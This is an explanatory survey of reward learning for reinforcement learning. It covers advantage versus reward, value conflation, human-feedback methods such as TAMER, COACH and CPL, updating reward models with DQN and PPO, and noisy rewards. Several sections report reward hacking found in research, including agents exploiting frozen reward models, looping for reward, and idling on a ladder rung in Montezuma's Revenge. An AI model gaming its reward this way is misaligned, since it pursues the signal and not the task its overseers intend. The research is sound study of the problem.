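In every state the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. With A* as the reward, no policy can therefore have a return above 0, and a policy that always takes the best action gets exactly 0. The best possible return from every state is 0, which gives

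Q′(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The action with the highest Q′ is also the best action under the true reward, whatever the value of γ. In the corridor, moving right scores 0 everywhere, while moving left scores −2 in B and C and −1 in A, where the robot bumps into the wall. No action scores above 0, so a robot that moves left in B or C can't make up the 2 points it loses.

This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so the immediate reward contains everything the agent needs to know about the future. In the paper's experiments, Q-learning, which DQN is based on, learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 synthetic comparisons than from the true reward. But reinforcement learning isn't needed here, because the agent can take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

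The paper uses this to reinterpret the training of language models. Training on single responses amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns of a conversation, so the result is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if developers added up scores over a conversation, because the score for a helpful clarifying question may already include credit for the better answer the question makes possible.

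### When the advantage is only approximate

A learned advantage function won't have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state. Suppose it overrates both moves in state A by 1.1, so that moving right scores 1.1 and bumping into the wall scores 0.1. An agent that picks the higher-scoring move still moves right, but one that maximises the discounted sum of scores can keep bumping into the wall forever. With γ = 0.99, that totals 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 1.1 for driving to the charger.

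Any path that returns to its starting state creates this risk. With a perfect advantage function, the advantages around such a loop sum to the negative of its regret, so the total is never positive. Errors can make the total positive if they add up to more than the regret. The agent then does best by never ending the episode, at least without discounting. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

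The paper tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, comparing agents that maximised the sum of the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action. Their performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which would do better. Subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there removed the difference, but the paper advises against this correction because it can change the optimal policy if people were actually judging partial return. Adding the zero-reward transitions described earlier brought the highest scores closer to 0 but not all the way. All these comparisons were synthetic and the agents stored their values in tables, so the results don't show how often DQN or PPO would get caught in a loop.

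### Value mistaken for reward

An advantage gives the agent nothing extra for remaining in a good position. A value does, at every step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and offset,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

with β above 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states and never ends. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1 and the terminal goal a large reward M. From the common state, trying to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, the agent can either stay or move to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

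Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. The best policy always moves on and averages a true reward of 1.12 per step. The values of the three states, relative to the common state, are 0, 16.8 and 18.9. The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one move away. With β = 0.2, the learned rewards are 0, 2.55 and 19.8. Always moving on now averages 1.31 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal gives 2.55. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. In this example, any β above about 0.13 has the same effect.

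Their first theorem shows that for any fixed β, however small, the policy that maximises the learned reward gets −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough. A second theorem shows how ordinary comparisons can produce complete conflation. Suppose people judge each of two moves from the same state by the starting state's reward plus the value of the end state. The reward is the same for both moves, so only the end states' values affect the choice. A reward model trained on the assumption that people compare partial returns treats these values as the end states' rewards. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, it learns V* plus a constant.

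The danger is greatest when the agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can easily remain in a state that leads to them. Marklund and colleagues point to the DQN-based agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward was high there. Marklund and colleagues ran no new training and concede that learned rewards in realistic tasks are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, but the game shows that a cruder mixture can cause the same behaviour.

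### Live feedback from trainers

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when people trained agents live with praise and criticism. Suppose a trainer gives the robot +1 for each move towards the charger and −0.5 for each move away. If the robot shuttles between C and B, it loses 0.5 and gains 1 on every round trip. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth 24.6 from C, while driving onto the charger is worth 1. Shuttling is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.82. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls such loops positive reward cycles and cites several earlier experiments in which they led to unintended behaviour, including work from Bradley Knox's 2012 thesis. A loop can more easily have a positive total when the trainer praises more and criticises less.

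Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, first published in 2008, avoids the cycles by ignoring feedback on later actions (γ = 0). It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. This relies on the trainer having already considered the long-term consequences. In the example, the robot would compare +1 with −0.5 in each cell and drive straight to the charger. Knox and Stone later tried a longer horizon, but according to MacGlashan and colleagues, this required a model of the environment and special treatment of the ends of episodes.

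TAMER assumes that people give an action the same feedback regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing some green cells. In the first two episodes, some people saw the dog cross the green cells, some saw it take a safe detour and others saw it take the best route. In the third episode, everyone saw it take the detour and gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, people praised the first step of the detour only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, giving it +9.8 if they had seen the dog cross the green cells, −18.3 if they had seen the detour and −10.8 if they had seen the best route.

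This suggests that feedback resembles the advantage over the agent's current policy, Aᵖ, rather than the optimal advantage, A*. Only Aᵖ can be positive. The match is loose, though, because if the dog always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is 0, not clearly negative. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on current behaviour than it is for any exact formula.

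MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

f ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A positive f always makes the action more likely. In trials on a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed on the two that combined simpler skills. One failure of TAMER was especially telling. After a burst of praise for staying still, a single, weaker reward for staying still lowered its prediction so far that the robot drove off. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these trials show that COACH can work with an expert trainer but not how it would do with a typical user.

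### DQN with γ = 0

Setting γ = 0 is enough to turn DQN into a version of TAMER. The target becomes the feedback itself, y = f, so the network learns the average feedback for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest average. DQN no longer needs bootstrapping or a target network, and adding a constant to all the feedback doesn't change which action the agent takes.

The drawback is that the agent can't plan beyond what the trainer has foreseen. If the feedback is the immediate reward, both moves in B score 0 in the original corridor, and the robot has no reason to go right. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a 10-by-10 gridworld, where TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards while Q-learning did well. TAMER also did poorly there with feedback based on the current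 policy's advantage. Such feedback is particularly hard to use with a replay buffer, which mixes early praise for an action with later criticism of it. If an action received +1 while it was an improvement and −1 once better ones were available, regression on both gives 0.

Q-learning also did well with this feedback in the gridworld, but Shah and colleagues could not guarantee that it converges. The feedback depends on the policy, which in turn changes with the feedback.

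### PPO with feedback as the advantage

PPO can use the feedback f directly in place of its estimated advantage:

min( ρₜ fₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) fₜ )

Using human feedback as the advantage removes the critic and the discounted sum of later temporal-difference errors. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, also describes COACH as replacing the critic with a human. The feedback needn't be an exact advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the unclipped update still converges to a local optimum if the average feedback is Qᵖ(s, a) minus any number that depends only on the state, where Qᵖ is the return under the current policy. A trainer who raises the feedback for every action in a state by the same amount therefore adds noise to the update without biasing it.

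Feeding the same signal to PPO as a reward is less robust, but Shah and colleagues showed why it can still work. Under the current policy, the average advantage of each later action is 0 by definition, so adding later advantages makes the update noisier without changing its expected value. This requires the feedback to average exactly 0. If a trainer is slightly too generous at every step, survival bias returns. Direct substitution avoids this bias because it uses each step's feedback separately.

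The method can't reuse old feedback, because a judgement of one policy may not apply to the next. It also relies on the trainer to notice long-term consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) restricts f to −1, 0 and 1, so the feedback determines the direction of an update but doesn't measure how much better an action was. COACH doesn't use clipping, so its results are only indirect evidence for the PPO version.

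### Learning the policy or Q-function directly

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) skips the reward model altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random by adding −α log π(a | s) to each reward. In this setting the optimal policy satisfies

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

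Substituting this into a discounted version of the regret model gives

P(1 preferred) = σ( α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over clip 1 − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over clip 2 )

Training adjusts the policy itself until it predicts people's choices. Suppose the policy moves right in B with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. With α = 1, it predicts that people will prefer moving right with probability σ(log 4) = 0.8. Training can't add a constant to these advantages, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training language models on comparisons without PPO, is the special case in which the clips being compared are single responses to the same prompt.

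When each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat a reward-based method, which first learns a reward and then a policy, on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. From camera images with the same kind of data, the two performed about equally, but CPL trained 1.6 times faster. PPO wasn't consistently better than CPL despite collecting 3.84 million additional steps, and it was very sensitive to the KL coefficient. These comparisons favour CPL somewhat, because the labels came from a trained agent's regret and CPL assumes that preferences reflect regret. With 100 or 500 real human preferences, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based method on one set of data from the one-legged Hopper, but 48 against 72 on one from a two-legged walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walker data followed fixed rules instead of judging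 regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to avoid both the partial-return assumption and the difficulty of training on a learned reward.

The form of CPL that Hejna and colleagues tested learns only from stored data, so it can't improve through trial and error. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving less weight to the rejected clip, so that the policy favours actions that appear in the data. Using CPL also requires knowing how heavily the person discounts the future.

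Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), a method from 2021, learns a Q-function directly from demonstrations. It uses a smooth version of the maximum, V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α ), and reads off the reward that any given Q-function implies:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

If Q(B, right) is 0.6, V(C) is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward for moving right in B is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.15. Training raises the implied rewards of the expert's moves while holding down the value of the starting states, so the Q-values can't grow everywhere. With discrete actions, this method uses DQN's network with a different loss. The formula subtracts future value from the Q-value to get the reward, so future value can't be counted twice. But V(s′) is the network's estimate, so errors can spread through bootstrapping, as in DQN. The learned Q-values also apply only to the environment where the demonstrations were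 collected, and the implied reward, like any reward inferred from demonstrations, may not carry over to a different one.

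## Reward models that change while the agent trains

A reward model's first comparisons usually show an untrained agent. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that those comparisons didn't cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Researchers therefore usually keep collecting comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Retraining improves the predictions, but the same action can receive a reward of 0.5 before retraining and 0.1 afterward. These changes cause more trouble for DQN, which reuses old data, than for PPO.

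### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent and the reward model at the same time, while people compared clips of the agent's recent behaviour. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed a randomly acting agent. The team collected the rest at a rate that halved over the first 2 million steps, as a compromise between having a good reward model early and saving comparisons for later behaviour. In Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence.

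To test whether it mattered when the labels were collected, they also trained agents with all the labels collected at the start. A program used the true reward to answer 700 comparisons for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. These agents did poorly. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A beginner at *Pong* loses many points and wins few, so the early clips presumably taught the reward model more about losing points than about winning them.

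Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward changed during training, and these methods had already worked with the changing rewards of adversarial imitation. They used A2C and TRPO, which are both on-policy, meaning that they learn only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. The choice was a precaution, as they didn't test DQN. A policy that has settled on one behaviour may still never explore another that now earns more reward, so they gave the TRPO agents a small bonus for keeping their actions random. PPO limits its updates in a similar way to TRPO, so it may need the same bonus.

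### One stored transition after a reward update

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose an early reward model gives 0.5 for moving from B to C and 1.0 for moving from C to the charger. DQN has learned these rewards well, so its value for moving right is 1.0 in C and 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4 in B. New comparisons then lower the two rewards to 0.1 and 0.6. The table shows the target for the stored move from B to C.

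| Situation | Reward | Value of C | Target for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| After the update, stored reward kept | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| After relabelling | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| After relabelling, once C's value is also correct | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Relabelling the stored rewards with the new model immediately removes 0.40 of the 0.76 error. The other 0.36 comes from the value of C, which DQN has to relearn from relabelled moves to the charger. Even after the main network learns the new value, the target for B uses the old one until the algorithm next copies the main network to the target network. In a longer corridor, the correction would spread back one cell at a time in the same way.

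Many versions of DQN also use prioritised replay, which samples a transition more often if its last recorded error was large. The move from B to C had an error of 0 before the update, so it has a low priority. Relabelling raises its error to 0.40, but the recorded priority stays low until the algorithm next samples the transition, so the values that the agent had learned best are the slowest to change. If the old transition is not relabelled, its target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04. Its error is then 0.40 once the network has learned the correct 0.64 from new experience, and the algorithm samples it more often than the new transitions. Resetting all priorities to the same value after each relabelling would be a simple precaution.

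A reward update can also shift every reward, because the scale and offset of inferred rewards are arbitrary. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 to the reward at each step raises every value by 1. The network then has to relearn every value, even though the best action stays the same. If the replay buffer keeps the old rewards, actions can look better or worse just because of when the agent tried them.

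PPO scores each new batch with the new reward model, so it is mainly the critic that is out of date. Suppose the policy always moves right, and the critic still predicts 1.4 for B and 1.0 for C. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of moving right in B is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, although the correct advantage is 0. The error in B's value lowers the advantages of both moves equally, so it adds noise without changing which move looks better. Errors in the values of A and C can do more harm, because each affects only one of the two moves. Raising λ reduces their effect. Training the critic alone for a few batches after each reward update should also help. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the problem as long as the same reward model scores the whole group.

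### A replay buffer without rewards

Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues tested DQN with a changing reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their replay buffer stored up to a million of the agent's transitions without rewards. The current reward model computed the rewards for each batch when it was sampled, so they never went out of date. With 32 transitions per batch and one batch every four steps, this took at least 800,000 reward calculations per 100,000 steps. Relabelling a full buffer once every 100,000 steps would take a million, so the two approaches need about the same amount of computation.

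Training consisted of 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed during a round. Between rounds, an annotator compared randomly chosen pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The researchers renormalised its output every 100,000 steps. They collected 500 comparisons before the first round and another 6,300 afterwards, at a falling rate. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, which allowed many more runs than human labelling would have.

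The Q-values still lagged behind the reward model, even though the rewards were up to date. The algorithm updated its target network every 8,000 steps, about 12 times per round, and each target included rewards from at most three steps. If the agent had stored its values in a table, a change in reward would have spread back only about 36 steps before the next reward model arrived. But with γ = 0.99, even a reward 100 steps away contributes 37% of its size to the Q-value. A neural network can spread changes faster by generalising between similar states, but its values probably still reflected a mixture of recent reward models.

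The agent also learned from demonstrations by an expert game tester, because in games that are hard to explore, the agent's early clips differ little in quality, which makes them hard for the annotator to compare. Before the first round, the agent trained on the demonstrations alone, with an additional loss that raised the Q-value of the expert's action above those of the other actions by a fixed margin. The demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer permanently. In some runs, the researchers also paired clips of the agent's initial behaviour with clips of the expert's and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without any human labelling.

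### Results in nine games

The table gives average scores for the demonstrator, for the agent with the automatic labels and all 6,800 comparisons answered by a program, and for the same algorithm trained on the true game score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
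| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true reward in *Pong* and *Private Eye* and worse in the other seven games. The agents trained on the learned reward had far less information about the score, because the comparisons covered less than 1% of their experience. In *Seaquest*, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which was less than the reward it would lose by surfacing instead of shooting.

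About 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. They hurt performance in *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played worse than the trained agents.

Six of the games also allow a rough comparison with the A2C agents of Christiano and colleagues. Without demonstrations, DQN scored 100 to A2C's 20 in *Breakout* and 1,600 to 0 in *Enduro*, but 3,000 to 10,000 in *Beamrider* and 5,800 to 13,000 in *Qbert*. The scores in *Pong* and *Seaquest* were similar. DQN had 6,800 comparisons and A2C had 5,500, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a changing reward. They do show that DQN can work with such a reward if it keeps its stored experience up to date.

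### Label errors and reward hacking

When contractors judged the comparisons instead of the program, the agent did better only in *Beamrider*, and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The contractors mislabeled 5–10% of the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the program's answers and found that this error rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

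Random mistakes were part of the explanation, but the contractors' preferences also differed from the game score. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes gained by letting the ball drop, because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. Neither relabelling nor more comparisons from the same people would correct such preferences.

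Ibarz and colleagues then took the final reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the reward model had already learned from every comparison, the new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In these three games the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed, which clearly shows overoptimisation. The comparisons had corrected the exploits that the first agent found, but the new agent found others.

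Continued labelling didn't prevent every exploit, and the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, particularly with noisy labels. But once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark it as worse. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. A reward model therefore needs labels on the behaviour of the agent currently training on it, even if it already has labels on another agent completing the same task.

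### Relabelling the whole buffer

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stores the rewards but recomputes all of them after every update of the reward model. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of DQN. SAC trains a separate policy network to choose continuous actions, but it learns Q-values from a replay buffer as DQN does, so outdated rewards distort its targets in the same way.

Before asking for any feedback, PEBBLE has the agent explore by rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already stored. This gives people more varied clips to compare, but it also fills the buffer with exploration bonuses unrelated to the task. Relabelling replaces these bonuses with the task reward, so the agent can also learn the task from its early exploration.

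On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also trained PPO on at least as many comparisons, but it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. These results don't isolate the effect of relabelling, because PEBBLE also explored first and chose its comparisons differently. Adding the exploration phase to PPO improved its performance on two of the three tasks.

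Their ablation is more direct evidence. They tested the algorithm with and without relabelling on one task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs of each version. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. A program made the comparisons, as in most of their experiments. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 50 comparisons they made themselves. Christiano and colleagues, who also gave the feedback themselves, had needed 900 for a similar backflip.

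Muslimani and Taylor later tested the effect of leaving only part of the buffer out of date, in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave 50,000 transitions from a randomly acting agent the lowest possible reward, 0, trained the reward model on these labels, and put the same transitions in the replay buffer, where later reward models relabelled them. On a two-legged walking task with numerical ratings, performance suffered when they left the zeros in place instead. The true rewards of these transitions were mostly close to 0, so even small errors may matter if they are never corrected. Muslimani and Taylor also used SAC, and ran this ablation on only one task. These studies include no comparable ablation for DQN, but DQN's targets include the stored reward just as SAC's do, so there is little reason to expect DQN to tolerate old rewards better.

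### Replay priorities after a change

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, studied the effect of changes on replay priorities. They point out that when an agent has adapted to a change, its oldest transitions often have the largest errors, so prioritised replay keeps returning to experience that no longer applies. Their method, DEER, trains a classifier to detect changes in the sequence of rewards. It then gives each transition from before the change a priority of

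2σ( −|Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)| )

where Q_old and Q_new are its values before and after the change. A transition whose value hasn't changed has a priority of 1, and one whose value has changed by 2 has a priority of 0.24. For newer transitions, DEER favours those whose values have changed most while the agent is still adapting, and then gradually returns to ordinary error-based priorities.

DEER was tested with SAC on simulated robots whose friction and joint damping changed halfway through training. After the most extreme change to a running robot, DEER averaged 9,856 points, compared with 8,044 for the next-best method and 5,204 for ordinary prioritised replay. Without a change, all the methods scored about the same.

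Duan and colleagues changed the robot's physics, not a learned reward. A change in physics makes old data less useful because the same action may now lead to a different next state. After a reward update, the old states and actions are still valid and only the rewards need recomputing. The experiment therefore supports resetting or correcting priorities after a reward update, but it isn't a reason to avoid old transitions whose rewards the algorithm has recomputed.

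### Language models: reweighting old comparisons

The standard procedure for language models is to train the reward model once, on responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, and then run PPO or GRPO against it. There are no old rewards to relabel, but the reward model becomes outdated as the language model's responses change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited comparisons if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly.

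Suppose people like answers of about 200 words, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Nearly all the original answers have between 50 and 150 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better. PPO then produces longer and longer answers. Once most of them exceed 200 words, "shorter is better" would be the more accurate rule, but the reward model would still learn that longer is better if we only collected more comparisons of the original answers.

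Asking people to compare the new answers would solve this, but it costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. The weight of a comparison on prompt x between a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

w = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / ( π₁(y₁ | x) π₁(y₂ | x) )

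where π is the current policy and π₁ is the model that wrote the responses. If both responses are now twice as likely as before, the comparison counts four times as much. If both are half as likely, it counts a quarter as much. In the example, the few original answers of more than 200 words would gain weight and could eventually reverse the rule.

The weights can become extreme because they multiply over every token. If each token in two 100-token responses is 5% more likely than before, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a handful of comparisons can dominate training. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, though this introduces some bias towards the old responses. A power of 0.5 would reduce 17,000 to about 130. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The part that accounts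 for chance shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it at intervals and run PPO in between. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, they report better results than both DPO and standard PPO with a fixed reward model. They don't claim that the method always reaches the best policy. Reweighting the original comparisons also can't correct the reward model's scores for behaviour that appears in none of them, such as a misleading style of answer that PPO finds during training.

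### Language models: collecting new comparisons

Other methods update the reward model with new data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online procedure that samples two responses from the current policy, collects a preference between them, adds it to a dataset and updates the reward model and the policy. The reward-fitting step also favours rewards under which the best policy would score highly, which encourages exploration of promising but uncertain responses. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also improves the policy and reward model together, so that the reward model keeps up with changes in the policy's responses.

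The order of the updates can matter too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes critiques, which a second model scores. Each iteration first updates the scoring model on current critiques for examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest. This way, the critique model never trains on scores from a model that is a whole iteration behind.

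Training can become unstable even with new comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online algorithms improved at first, but their performance dropped sharply after some number of batches. The paper's own algorithm alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and avoids this drop with an adjustment the paper calls an affirmative nudge. In the same paper, updating the policy directly from new comparisons, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than training on a fixed set of comparisons, but not nearly as well as the version with a reward model.

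## Rewards that are sometimes wrong

Relabelling updates stored rewards to match the latest reward model, but that model can still be wrong. The harm from its errors depends on their pattern as well as their number.

Suppose the robot in the three-cell corridor gets its reward from a sensor that should read 1 when the robot reaches the charger and 0 after any other move. If the sensor adds or subtracts 0.2 at random, the errors average out to zero. DQN's values converge to the correct averages and PPO's errors mostly cancel within a large batch, so the main effect is that training needs more data. The errors also make DQN overestimate values slightly more.

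Suppose instead that the sensor misses 30% of arrivals and reports a success after 10% of other moves, wherever the robot is. The average reading is now 0.7 for an arrival and 0.1 for any other move. With γ = 0.9, driving straight from A to the charger returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.7 ≈ 0.76, while wandering forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The robot therefore learns to avoid the charger, and more data reinforces this behavior.

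Finally, suppose sunlight falls on cell B and the sensor reads 1 every time the robot enters it. The robot can collect these false rewards by moving back and forth between A and B. Because the errors all happen in cell B, a single error rate doesn't describe them well, even if the overall rate is no higher than before.

### Surrogate rewards

If errors occur at fixed, known rates, the agent can replace each reading with a number that has the right average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, call this number a surrogate reward. Let e₊ be the probability that a success reads as a failure and e₋ the probability that a failure reads as a success. For a true reward r of 1 or 0, the average reading is e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) r. Solving for r gives the surrogate for a reading r̃:

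r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, a reading of 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a reading of 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. The average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 after a true success and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 after a true failure. In the corridor, driving straight to the charger is again worth 0.81 on average and wandering is worth 0.

When the reward has only two values, fixed error rates only shift and rescale the average reward. As long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1, this can't change the best policy in a task of fixed length, so the correction matters mainly when episodes can end early. With three or more values, errors can also change which action has the higher average reward. Suppose an action with a true reward of 2 reads as 0 in 60% of cases. Its average reading is 0.8, so it looks worse than an action that always earns 1. Wang and colleagues correct for this with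 a confusion matrix C, which contains the probability that each true reward produces each reading. They replace the readings with the surrogate rewards C⁻¹R, where R lists the true reward values. In this example, a reading of 2 becomes 5, which restores the average of 2.

Wang and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal Q-function if C is known and invertible and the learning rate falls in the usual way. The proof doesn't cover DQN's neural network. The surrogates are noisier than the true rewards. In the two-valued example, the surrogate for a true success has a standard deviation of 0.76, although the true reward is always 1. An agent would need about 58 observations of the same successful move to estimate its reward with a standard error of 0.1.

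The paper's upper bound on the number of samples rises steeply as the readings become less informative. It grows with 1/det(C)², where the determinant det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋ for two-valued rewards. This factor is 2.8 in the example. If both error rates are 45%, it is 100, and the surrogates are 5.5 and −4.5. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate with the raw reading, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

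The error rates are usually unknown. To estimate them, the algorithm collects repeated readings for each state and action, treats the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same, because otherwise real variation would be counted as error. It also fails for the sunlit cell, where the most common reading is wrong.

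### Results with DQN and PPO

Wang and colleagues tested DQN on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7 (on a scale where 0 means no errors), DQN scored 17 with the noisy rewards, 186 with surrogate rewards based on the known error rates, and 189 with surrogates based on estimated rates. The low score is probably due to termination bias, because when most rewards are −1, the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. Since the true reward in CartPole never varies, the surrogates mainly had to restore its sign.

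The Atari experiments with PPO are a harder test. Averaged over five games, surrogates based on known error rates raised the score by 70% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 120% at 0.3. Surrogates based on estimated rates raised it by 85% and 81% at those noise levels. Results varied widely between games. At 0.3, using the known rates raised the score in *Carnival* from 920 to 4,220, but using the estimated rates lowered it in *Seaquest* from 409 to 262. Wang and colleagues normally trained only three policies per setting, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

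Averaging recent rewards is a natural way to reduce errors with a mean of zero. In tests on CartPole, averaging the raw rewards generally failed to produce the best policy, because it removes the noise but not the bias. Averaging the surrogate rewards often sped up learning.

### Predicting the true reward with a network

Surrogate rewards treat every reading separately, even when the agent has seen many similar situations. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) trains a network to use that experience. The network takes a state, action and next state and predicts how likely the reading is to fall into each of several intervals. The algorithm then moves the actual reading into the most likely interval.

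For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and are divided into five intervals of length 2. The true reward is 3, which is in the second interval, but an error shifts the reading up three intervals to 9. If the network predicts that the second interval is the most likely one for this situation, the algorithm subtracts three interval lengths, or 6, and recovers the true reward. Using the most likely interval avoids the extra noise of surrogate rewards, but it recovers the true reward only if the correct interval is also the most common one.

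An ordinary classification loss treats all wrong intervals alike, so a network that has seen mostly poor rewards tends to classify a rare good one as poor too. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to readings that lie far from the predicted interval. If the right number of intervals is unknown, they train several networks, each with a different number of intervals. Merging distinct readings into one interval makes prediction look easier than it is, so the loss rises as the intervals get finer and levels off at the right number. The method uses this pattern to choose the number of intervals.

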